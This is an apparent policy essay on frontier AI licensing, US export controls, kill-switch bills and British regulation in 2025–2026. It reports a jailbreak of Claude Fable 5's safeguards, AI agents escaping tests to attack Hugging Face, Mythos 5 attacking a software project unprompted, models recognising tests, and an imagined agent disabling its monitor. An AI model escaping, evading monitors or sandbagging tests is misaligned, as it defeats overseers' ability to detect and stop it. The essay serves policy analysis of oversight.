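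Engineers can analyse a reactor's safety because they understand how it works, but nobody understands a frontier model nearly as well. Unlike a reactor, a model can also be stolen by copying its files. Opponents of AI licensing usually point to the delays in nuclear licensing. In February 2012, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, nearly four years after the application. It had not approved a new reactor since 1978. High costs and weak demand explain much of that gap, but a regulator also has a reason to be too cautious, because it takes the blame for accidents and seldom for power stations that were never built.

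### The early case for licensing AI

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed to a Senate committee that the government create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of ability. Two months later Markus Anderljung and colleagues made the academic case in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that frontier models pose three problems for ordinary regulation: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in use, and models can spread quickly through theft or open publication.

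Anderljung and colleagues wanted government to develop safety standards, find ways to enforce them, and make developers register and report so that officials would know what was being developed. The strongest enforcement measure was licensing, which might apply to training as well as release. They thought licensing was justified only for the most dangerous activities, where other approaches looked inadequate, and warned that such measures could be excessive for the models of 2023. Several of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, so critics saw the proposal as an attempt by the leading companies to keep competitors out.

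Altman later changed his mind. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring companies to get government approval to release powerful AI would be disastrous for American leadership.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make testing compulsory. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Energy Department, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories and some of the world's fastest computers, would have 90 days to set up a testing programme. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that did not comply could not legally release its model and would pay at least $1 million for each day of the violation.

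*Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, in the trade publication Biometric Update, calls this pre-market approval, but the bill sets no standard that a model must meet before release. The department would give the developer a report on the risks it found, and a developer that had cooperated fully could release the model the next day, even if the report was alarming. The bill also doesn't specify whether the tests must be finished before release. If they must, a slow department could delay a model without refusing it.

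The minimum fine of $1 million a day would probably not hurt the largest companies, although Biometric Update expects the fine to hurt even them. A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day, so the minimum fine would be less than 2 per cent of its revenue. But the bill sets no maximum, and few large companies would openly break a federal law.

Loss of control is one of the main things the tests would check for, but the definition covers any system that "operates beyond the scope intended", including a chatbot that ignores an instruction to answer in French. The department would need a much narrower working definition to get useful statistics.

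The sponsors intended the programme to gather evidence for a permanent system. Within 360 days the department would have to send Congress a plan, including any licensing requirements it recommended. It would also have to develop options for dealing with superintelligence, up to nationalisation. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill provides no new money, and predicts that compulsory disclosure backed by penalties would grow into active regulation. The Senate sent the bill to its commerce committee. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before January 2027.

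### Executive Order 14409

The Trump administration did not want to build such a system until April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said the model could find thousands of critical software flaws and was too dangerous to release publicly. It gave access only to selected organisations that could use the model to repair their own systems. White House officials began to discuss reviewing models before release. Their early plan would have given the government access to models but no power to block their release.

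Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 20 May that a draft order asked developers to share models voluntarily at least 90 days before public release. Trump dropped the order, and one source said he "just hates regulation". According to Lawfare, opponents had warned that a voluntary review could turn into licensing and give China the lead.

On 2 June he signed a milder version, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 3 requires several agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models score highly enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies must also design a voluntary framework through which a developer can ask whether its model counts, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose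 the "trusted partners" who will get it early.

Under the order, the access lasts up to 30 days before a model is released to the trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. News reports often describe the period as ending at public release instead. The order sets no test that a model must pass and gives no instructions for what officials should do if a model alarms them.

Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in section 3 "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Officials therefore can't use section 3 as their legal basis for a licence, but the clause doesn't affect their powers under other laws. A White House official later told Axios that the order bars any such requirement, which goes further than the text. Section 5 adds that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a company that thought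 the voluntary framework had become compulsory could not sue under section 3(c).

### Fable and Mythos go offline

Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those other powers. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of a new model: Claude Fable 5 for the public, with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners, with fewer. On 12 June the department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend all access by foreign nationals.

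Under American export controls, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export", which may need a licence. The letter therefore applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees and, as worded, to testers at Britain's AISI. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

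The concern turned out to come from a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way round Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, Fable gave attackers nothing they didn't already have. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in reaching that conclusion, but the government has published no evidence against it.

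The affair also shows the limits of testing before release. American officials, AISI and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch, yet the government withdrew the model three days after it. Anthropic had said openly that some jailbreaks (tricks for getting around safeguards) would work, because no developer knows how to prevent all of them. It argued that if the government treated every narrow jailbreak as a reason for recall, no frontier developer could release anything. Without a published standard, nobody could tell which jailbreaks were serious enough to justify a recall.

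Anthropic and the government settled the matter in under three weeks. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic also promised the government more early access to its models, along with staff and computing power for testing them.

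The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He withdrew the controls in a notice saying "a license is no longer required" to export the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

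### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

While Fable was offline, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 to the public, but the administration asked it to start with a small group. Altman told staff in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June OpenAI gave access to about 20 organisations that the government had approved, as *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the most capable version did not reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety framework.

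On 8 July Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had cleared a general launch, which followed the next day. A White House official objected to that description, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". The White House gave a similar reply when CNBC reported that, under a programme called Gold Eagle, Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for their lists of early users (The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*).

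The framework required by the June order was supposed to make all this more regular. Officials showed it to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia at a meeting on 4 August. People briefed on the meeting told Axios that the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither phrase clearly. Various officials would take part in a review, but no single office would be in charge. During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed records of who used it. The framework exempts models with openly published weights, although officials told companies they might include these models later (Mitchell, *Scoop*, 2026).

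Companies at the meeting could not copy or photograph the document, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that they were largely relying on memory. One source summed up the definition of a covered model as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". Developers that were not invited know even less. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House left most open-source developers out of the preview and that a coalition of groups from left and right wants the text published.

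There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret. If the NSA published its hacking tests, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and foreign governments would learn what it considers dangerous. These reasons don't apply to the procedure. Tech Policy Press proposes that officials keep the tests classified but publish a simple threshold, based on computing power or ability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. The White House gave a weaker defence of secrecy. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) quotes an official as saying that being unclassified doesn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

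The system kept operating through the autumn. In early September Altman called the government's review of Astra, OpenAI's next model, a "productive process" (Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026)). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner listed the questions it left open.

### A licence by another name?

Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist at the Center for American Progress, a Democratic-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the United States now has licensing without a licensing law. He says the administration decides what standard a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public gets it. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House in 2025, has also described the system as de facto licensing. On this view, the treatment of Anthropic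 was a threat to other AI companies, and OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks later because it had seen what could happen.

The administration replies that companies cooperate by choice, because they get the NSA's help in finding weaknesses and avoid the embarrassment of releasing something dangerous. AISI's testing is also voluntary, and few people call it licensing. OpenAI described its limited launch as a response to a request. In this account, the export controls were a separate measure against a particular danger, and the government withdrew them once Anthropic had dealt with that danger.

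Both accounts depend on what would happen to a company that said no, and the written rules give different answers for each instrument.

| | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Order 14409 and the August framework | Export controls of 12 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer needs | Participation in government tests | Nothing | A licence for any access by foreigners |
| Standard for approval | None | None published | None published |
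| Penalty for refusing | At least $1 million a day | None | For wilful violations, up to $1 million and 20 years in prison |
| Recourse to the courts | Ordinary | The order creates no enforceable rights | Very limited, because Congress exempted export controls from most judicial review |

The framework is formally voluntary, but the government asking for cooperation can also impose export controls overnight without publishing a reason. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, thinks a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a national security risk in its model (高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*). No frontier developer is publicly known to have tried to refuse. The critics' description is therefore more accurate for models that worry officials, while the review of other models may be as voluntary as the White House maintains.

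The legal basis is doubtful either way. Just Security argues that a president cannot create a mandatory permit system without a statute, and that courts would quickly stop one. Export control law is such a statute, but Congress wrote it to keep technology from foreign rivals, not to decide what Americans may use. Anthropic might have had a good case that the department had exceeded its powers. It negotiated instead, as a company losing customers every day usually would, so no court has ruled on the question.

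### Secrecy and the abuse of power

Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but he objects that outsiders cannot check whether it was. He imagines the government naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democrats, or delaying a model while it clears a competitor in which the president's family has invested. Officials could also demand changes to what a model says about politics in return for letting it go on sale.

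These cases are hypothetical, and there is no public evidence that any of them has happened. But the administration had other quarrels with Anthropic in 2026. The Defense Department had been trying since February to designate the company a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over a military contract, which makes it harder to be sure that the June order was only about a jailbreak. Published rules would also help an honest official show that a refusal was not political.

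A more ordinary risk is that the government will run the approval system incompetently. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the system "almost vibes-based" and said the government had not hired the experts it needed (PYMNTS). Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask what standards it was using and why it had restricted Anthropic's models.

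### Should Congress make approval compulsory?

Many of the system's critics want a law that would give the government more formal power. In its statement protesting the June order, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Conner would let the president temporarily restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the June order already lays the foundation for a compulsory system because it creates a government benchmark for deciding when a model has become dangerous.

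A statute could close gaps in a voluntary scheme. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists three: major developers may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. Britain's voluntary arrangements have the same gaps.

The first argument against compulsory approval is that the tests may be unreliable. Suppose that 5 in every 100 frontier models are too dangerous to release, and that an agency's tests catch 80 per cent of those but also wrongly fail 10 per cent of the safe ones. The agency would stop 4 dangerous models and hold back 9 or 10 safe ones. Leaving aside running costs, this is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as holding back a safe one. If dangerous models can detect when they are being tested, and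 only 20 per cent of them fail as a result, the agency would stop one dangerous model while still holding back as many safe ones, and the required ratio would rise to 9.5.

A possible catastrophe easily passes either threshold. A narrow jailbreak of the kind that took Fable offline might pass neither, because hundreds of millions of people lost a useful product. A licensing law should therefore allow refusals only for the gravest risks, as Anderljung and colleagues recommended. More worryingly, the second set of figures implies that four of the five dangerous models would go on sale with the government's approval, and customers would probably trust them more because of it.

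Licensing, like audits, would burden small developers more than large ones. Secrecy makes this imbalance worse, so a published law might leave small companies better off than the present system does.

In the US, a requirement for approval before release could also be challenged as an unconstitutional restraint on speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the rule that he needed an export licence to publish encryption software. In 1999 a panel of appeal judges ruled that the licensing scheme unconstitutionally restrained speech, partly because it gave officials unlimited discretion without prompt review by a court. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Nobody knows whether judges would treat a model's weights as speech. If they did, a law with clear criteria, deadlines and a quick appeal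 would be much more likely to survive a challenge than the arrangements of 2026.

### What hacking tests reveal about control

The June order is about hacking and doesn't mention loss of control. According to the Congressional Research Service, the order continues a shift in US policy from AI safety, which includes whether a system's values match people's, towards protecting computer systems from attack.

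The two subjects overlap, because a model that can't hack would have trouble escaping from a well-secured developer. A high score on the NSA's benchmark is therefore a useful warning. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July reached it by hacking. If the review makes a developer improve its security, it also makes an escape less likely.

A benchmark of ability does not measure whether a model will respect limits. For example, the government lifted its restrictions on Mythos 5 at the end of June, after weeks of work on whether a user could trick the public version into helping with an attack. In AISI's July test, the same model attacked a real software project without anyone tricking it. AISI had switched off the safeguards that the government had been examining, so the approval was not exactly wrong, but it dealt with misuse by people rather than what the model might do on its own.

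Humans could lose control of an AI model without much hacking on its part. The model might deceive the people who supervise it, or do so much of a company's research that its staff no longer understand what they are approving. A model with modest cyber skills could do either, and officials relying on the benchmark would have no reason to examine it. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill's list of risks is better suited to keeping AI under control than the order's. Its tests would cover deception and attempts to subvert oversight, and the department's plan for Congress would have to discuss automated AI development.

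### Models that nobody releases

Approval before release comes too late to prevent an accident while the company is using the model internally. For example, a developer might finish a model on 1 March, put it to work on research the next day, and plan to give it to trusted partners on 1 May. The 30-day government review would begin on 1 April, when thousands of copies might already have been writing code on the company's own network for a month. The models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased, so a release licence would not have stopped them.

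In August officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, rather than early versions. This timing suits tests of a product's safeguards, which developers often finish last, but it is too late for checking whether the model is safe to use in internal research. The framework would limit which employees could use a model during the 30-day review, though it is unclear from Axios' account whether these are government reviewers or the developer's own researchers. If they are the researchers, this limit is the only part of the framework that directly addresses internal use, and it would end with the review.

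A strict release licence could increase the danger. If selling a model requires approval that could take months or be refused, but using it internally requires no permission, a developer has more reason to keep its best model for itself and use it to build the next one. Outsiders would see less of the most capable systems, and the company would still benefit fully from faster research. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed keeping models internal in this way for safety reasons.

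The Hawley-Blumenthal bill goes a little further. Its ban on unapproved deployment does not cover internal use, because the bill defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody. But companies must take part in testing once they take steps to begin a large training run, so the Energy Department could ask for the weights of a model that has never left the developer's custody. A company might argue, however, that such a model is not "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", as the bill requires.

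A legislature mainly worried about loss of control would require approval earlier, as drug and nuclear regulators do. The FDA reviews a medicine before the first human trial, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews a reactor before anyone builds it. The equivalent for AI would be a licence to start a very large training run, or to give a new model access to the company's research systems. But before training there is no model to test, so officials could judge only the developer's security and plans. A licence for internal use could be based on tests of the model, but the agency would have to know what a company was running on its own computers. A developer that ignored the rule would also leave far less evidence than one that put an unlicensed model on sale.

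## Powers to inspect, correct and stop

A licence determines whether a model may go into use. A government may also have to deal with a model that proves dangerous once in use, perhaps because the test it passed was inadequate or because nobody outside the company tested it.

To find out what an AI company is doing, officials need a legal right to read its logs, enter its buildings and question its engineers. They also need conditions set in advance that entitle them to act. A named person must have authority at any hour to order the company to correct or stop a system, and the company must be technically able to obey. Some orders will be mistakes, so the company also needs a quick way to appeal.

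Aviation regulators can inspect aircraft, order corrections and ground fleets, but they can still act too slowly. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the design would cause about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody corrected it. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people, and the agency grounded the fleet three days later.

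The United States had no comparable procedure for AI in June 2026, when it used export controls to force Claude Fable 5 offline. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, called the controls a "blunt trade instrument" that left officials with no option between doing nothing and a shutdown with worldwide effects.

### An order under the AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to create a proper procedure. They did so days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is dated 13 July, so they had evidently started work before the disclosure.

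The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power at cloud prices. At $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its top speed, $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, a little below California's threshold. The duties fall on companies that offer such a system to others through an online service and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. They would not apply to a developer that had built a dangerous model but sold nothing. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions every year, and could close that gap when it does.

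Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the department would make rules through CISA, its cyber defence agency. The rules would require companies to be able to stop a model running, cut off its users, suspend an account or pattern of use, and shut the system down completely. The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. The bill doesn't require anyone to rehearse a shutdown, though the department would publish voluntary standards for carrying one out.

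An emergency order is possible only after a "covered incident". A system causes one if it interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down, hides an ability, intention or action from a monitor, or does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of damage. A "loss-of-control scenario" also counts, which the bill defines as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

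These triggers are much wider than the injury test in California's SB 53. Read literally, the last one covers a customer-service agent that keeps offering refunds nobody authorised. Any order has to be proportionate, so the department could not lawfully shut down a frontier model over refunds, but it would have wide discretion over when to step in.

In another respect, the triggers may be too narrow, because they exclude anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face after escaping from a test, and Claude Mythos 5 attacked a software project during one. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the department could argue that the exclusion ends when a model breaks out. A company could reply that "other structured testing" is not limited to controlled environments. As drafted, the bill might therefore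 not allow an order in the case that Lieu cites as the reason for the bill. Congress could fix this by adding that the exclusion does not apply once a system affects anyone outside the test.

Suppose on Monday 1 March 2027 an agent working for a large developer's customers disables part of the system monitoring it. The company notices that afternoon and tells CISA immediately, although the bill would allow it 15 days. The secretary of homeland security consults the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, as required, and sends an order at nine the next morning.

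| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 March, 9 a.m. | The secretary orders the company to stop the model |
| As soon as practicable | The company stops it, preserves its weights and activity records, warns users and confirms that it has obeyed |
| After the confirmation | Officials verify this through an audit, remote data or an inspection on site |
| 4 March, 9 a.m. | Deadline for asking the secretary to reconsider; the order stays in force meanwhile |
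| 9 March | Deadline for the secretary's answer to a petition filed on 4 March; silence counts as a refusal |
| 1 May | Deadline for asking the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order |

The secretary must also report to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline. It sets no expiry date for an order and no test for when the model may come back. Even if a company's engineers were satisfied that the fault was gone, the company would still need the secretary to agree.

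The penalty for defying an order is up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. Even that may be too low for the largest companies. A developer with $7.3 billion in annual revenue would lose $20 million a day by obeying, the same as the maximum fine, but one with $20 billion would lose about $55 million a day. The attorney general could also ask a court to enforce the order. Defying a judge is much more serious for executives than a fine, but going to court takes time.

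Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a group that supports the bill, predicted in a statement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office that developers able to monitor and shut down their agents would release products sooner and win customers from rivals. If he is right, most companies will build good shutdown systems without a law. The bill would still matter for a company that hadn't built one, or that had a working one but didn't want to use it.

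The Trump administration has argued that heavy restrictions could make American AI less competitive. Requiring companies to keep an off switch is one of the lighter restrictions Congress could impose, since it places little burden on them until an emergency. But when the kill switch bill appeared, lawmakers had not agreed on any federal framework, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Like other bills in this Congress, the bill will lapse in January 2027 if it has not passed.

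### The SAFE AI Act

By the end of November, the kill switch was part of more ambitious proposals. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act on 19 November. Jacobs promised a narrow emergency power to halt models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The three released a full discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

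Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer improves its models or how much it puts into developing them, and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, conclude that these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

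The draft is unusual among stop powers because officials could use it to correct what a company is doing well before an emergency. It also covers a company's internal use of AI, which release licences do not. The embedded evaluators would give the government its own information, whereas under the Kill Switch Act officials would mostly learn of an incident from the company.

The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost as soon as the law passed, but Hashim and colleagues report that most of the other measures would take 18 months to come into effect. Until then, the government could halt a model but would lack the evaluators to advise it when to do so. If the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete kept doubling in under five months, the pace AISI's directors reported, it would grow more than twelvefold over those 18 months. Congress could shorten the gap by giving officials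 the right to inspect as soon as the law passes, since an inspection needs far less preparation than a set of safety standards.

Several other proposals contain similar powers.

| Proposal | Who could order a stop | Trigger | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of homeland security | A covered incident has occurred | Introduced in the House in July |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce secretary | A serious and immediate danger | Discussion draft |
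| FRONTIER Act, July text | Commerce secretary | An imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced in the House; since revised |
| California's recommendations | The state | An emergency | Recommendations to the legislature |

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes the emergency orders in the July text. The revised text also lets the government block dangerous models. A fourth federal bill, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before every release of an advanced model. California's governor published the state's recommendations on 18 November. They include emergency shutdowns and a requirement that developers have verified plans for containing a model, and they would let the state cap recursive self-improvement.

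Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, written for companies' risk managers, objects that terms such as "emergency" and "serious and immediate danger" require judgement, so whoever holds the power will have to interpret them under pressure. This is a fair criticism, but a precise list can omit important events. The drafters of the Kill Switch Act tried to name the dangerous events in advance, and by excluding testing they may have left out the most important one of the year. A law could list events that always justify an inspection and keep a broader test of danger for a shutdown.

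### Britain's promised law

Britain considered binding rules earlier than this. In its manifesto for the 2024 election, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour won, and the new government set out its legislative plans in the King's Speech that July. It mentioned requirements for the developers of such models but announced no bill. That November Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said he would legislate the following year, turn the companies' voluntary agreements into legal duties and make AISI independent of ministers.

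The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had postponed the bill because they wanted to align with the new Trump administration. In June it reported a further delay of at least a year so that ministers could prepare a broader bill that also covered the use of copyrighted work to train AI. Britain still had no frontier AI law at the start of December 2026.

Waiting had some advantages, because a bill written in 2024 would probably have relied on a computing-power threshold and on tests that models now recognise. But ministers could have taken simple powers to inspect and to order a shutdown without settling how to measure anything. The government had neither power when agents began escaping in the summer of 2026.

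Members of the House of Lords then called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports the objection that such a switch would do little to reduce British firms' dependence on foreign technology. A shutdown could make that dependence more harmful, since a hospital that relied on an American model would lose it immediately.

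On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the government would consider strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with AI, including systems that evade human oversight, and would look at how to collect reports of near misses. Narayan advised developers not to release a system whose risks they could not adequately control, but he had no power to order this.

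### The clause in the cyber bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates rules from 2018 that require operators of essential services, such as electricity grids and hospitals, to protect their computer systems. Ministers introduced it in November 2025, before the escapes. The original text extended the rules to large data centres and let regulators designate important suppliers as "critical", which would make those suppliers subject to the same rules. It also allowed ministers to give directions to regulated organisations when a threat to their systems endangered national security.

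The government tabled its AI amendment on 19 October 2026. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) says it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems and make developers test their own models, with sanctions for those that refuse. Smith argues that if an energy company used an AI model, the bill could cover both the model and its developer as a critical supplier, wherever the developer was based. The same could happen if the company had built its system on a model with openly published weights.

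Developers come under the law through their customers, which limits what the clause can do about loss of control. A developer whose model helps to run the National Grid is clearly connected to an essential British service, but a developer training a more dangerous model in Texas that it has not yet sold is not. If one company had both models, regulators might use its connection to the grid to ask about the unsold model, but the company could reasonably say that the grid did not depend on it.

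Ministers would still have to consult the industry and make secondary legislation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, so companies could object to particular duties before they take effect. The government also proposed to share information abroad only with partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). This limit should reassure developers worried about their secrets, while still allowing information to be shared with AISI's American counterpart.

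Smith's complaint about scrutiny is harder to answer. Parliament should have had more than an afternoon to debate a power to inspect the most important technology companies in the world. The government tabled the clause at the last stage when Parliament could substantially change the bill, and Smith expected members to have one real opportunity to debate it, on 26 October. Members will have little chance to improve the details later, because Parliament normally has to accept or reject secondary legislation as a whole.

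### The committee's report and the minister's answer

On 18 November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*, which identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The first is the lack of an agreed limit on risk. The MPs called for a regulator separate from AISI and made recommendations on containing models and on internal deployment, which Britain's voluntary tests have only begun to cover.

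AISI's voluntary testing depends on companies being candid with it. Keeping AISI separate from the regulator would help to protect that candour, because the regulator could impose fines and shutdowns while AISI continued its research. But if AISI discovered that a model was disabling the systems that monitor it, AISI could hardly keep this from the regulator, and the companies would know that. Parliament would have to specify which findings AISI must hand over, and probably limit them to serious dangers.

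The government normally has two months to reply to a committee, so a formal answer would be due in mid-January 2027. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave an informal one on 6 December. He told the BBC that Britain could lose access to frontier models if it took "a legal step" to regulate them, and that no country could pass such a law on its own (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). He also rejected a legal duty to have models independently tested before release. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, had called that same week for testing before release to become normal.

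Reynolds's worry is worth taking seriously, because British companies use American models for work that includes defending their own networks, but there is little evidence for it. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the US, companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU. The EU has a law on general-purpose models and Britain doesn't, so the difference suggests that such a law might affect a few releases in every hundred. Companies might react more strongly to a power to shut models down, which European companies and regulators have not tested on a frontier model either.

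Constantin notes a Guardian report that officials also feared AISI would lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created. If they were right, companies might not care much whether the regulator was a separate body. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, replied to Reynolds that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Both men can be right, because a company can still decide that Britain, a small part of its market, is not worth the trouble of meeting those terms.

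Reynolds's position is also hard to reconcile with the October clause, which would let his own government demand tests from foreign developers. Ministers may see the clause as a way to protect British infrastructure and a frontier law as an attempt to govern the industry, but an American company facing such a demand might see no difference between the two.

### Would anyone act in time?

RAND Europe's 2025 report on preparing for loss of control divides the response to an emergency into three steps. Somebody has to detect the problem, warn people who can act, and contain the system. Legal powers help mainly with the second and third steps, and they are useless if nobody detects the problem.

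Detection depends heavily on the developers' own monitors, and AISI's sandbox tests showed that a monitor can miss an escape, in which case the company can't report it. The victim of an attack may notice first, without knowing that an AI agent was responsible. Britain's new National Agentic Security Unit could help by comparing reports from different victims, if those victims know to send them.

The next step, escalation, relies on slow human procedures. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest break-in to AISI's hardest simulated network took 5 hours 18 minutes. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company would have 15 days to report an incident, 68 times as long. The FRONTIER Act's deadline is shorter, at 72 hours or 24 in an emergency, but still exceeds the time the break-in took. The Cabinet Office acknowledges that an incident involving AI agents could move faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments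 are designed to handle. The National Cyber Security Centre and AISI are working on how to respond.

A government can shorten the delay by deciding in advance who calls whom and practising the procedure. An exercise would show, for example, whether the secretary of homeland security could reach the commerce secretary and the intelligence director in the middle of the night, and whether any of them could understand the engineers. It might also persuade Congress to let CISA's director impose a short restriction alone while the others were being contacted.

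How defenders can contain an AI agent depends on where its model is running. The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted on other people's computers, but their model ran on machines that OpenAI controlled. A developer that controls the machines can stop an agent by cutting off its computing power. Any programs the agent has already planted elsewhere will keep running without its direction, so defenders still have to find them.

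It is far worse if an agent copies its weights to a computer outside the company. The size of frontier models helps a little, because a copy needs expensive hardware to run. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which nearly fills the memory of a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips. Most such hardware belongs to cloud companies, which could look for the copy. The Kill Switch Act would give the government little help with this, because a company that only rents out chips does not offer a frontier model and so could not receive an order. Extending the orders to large data centres would close a more important gap than raising the fines.

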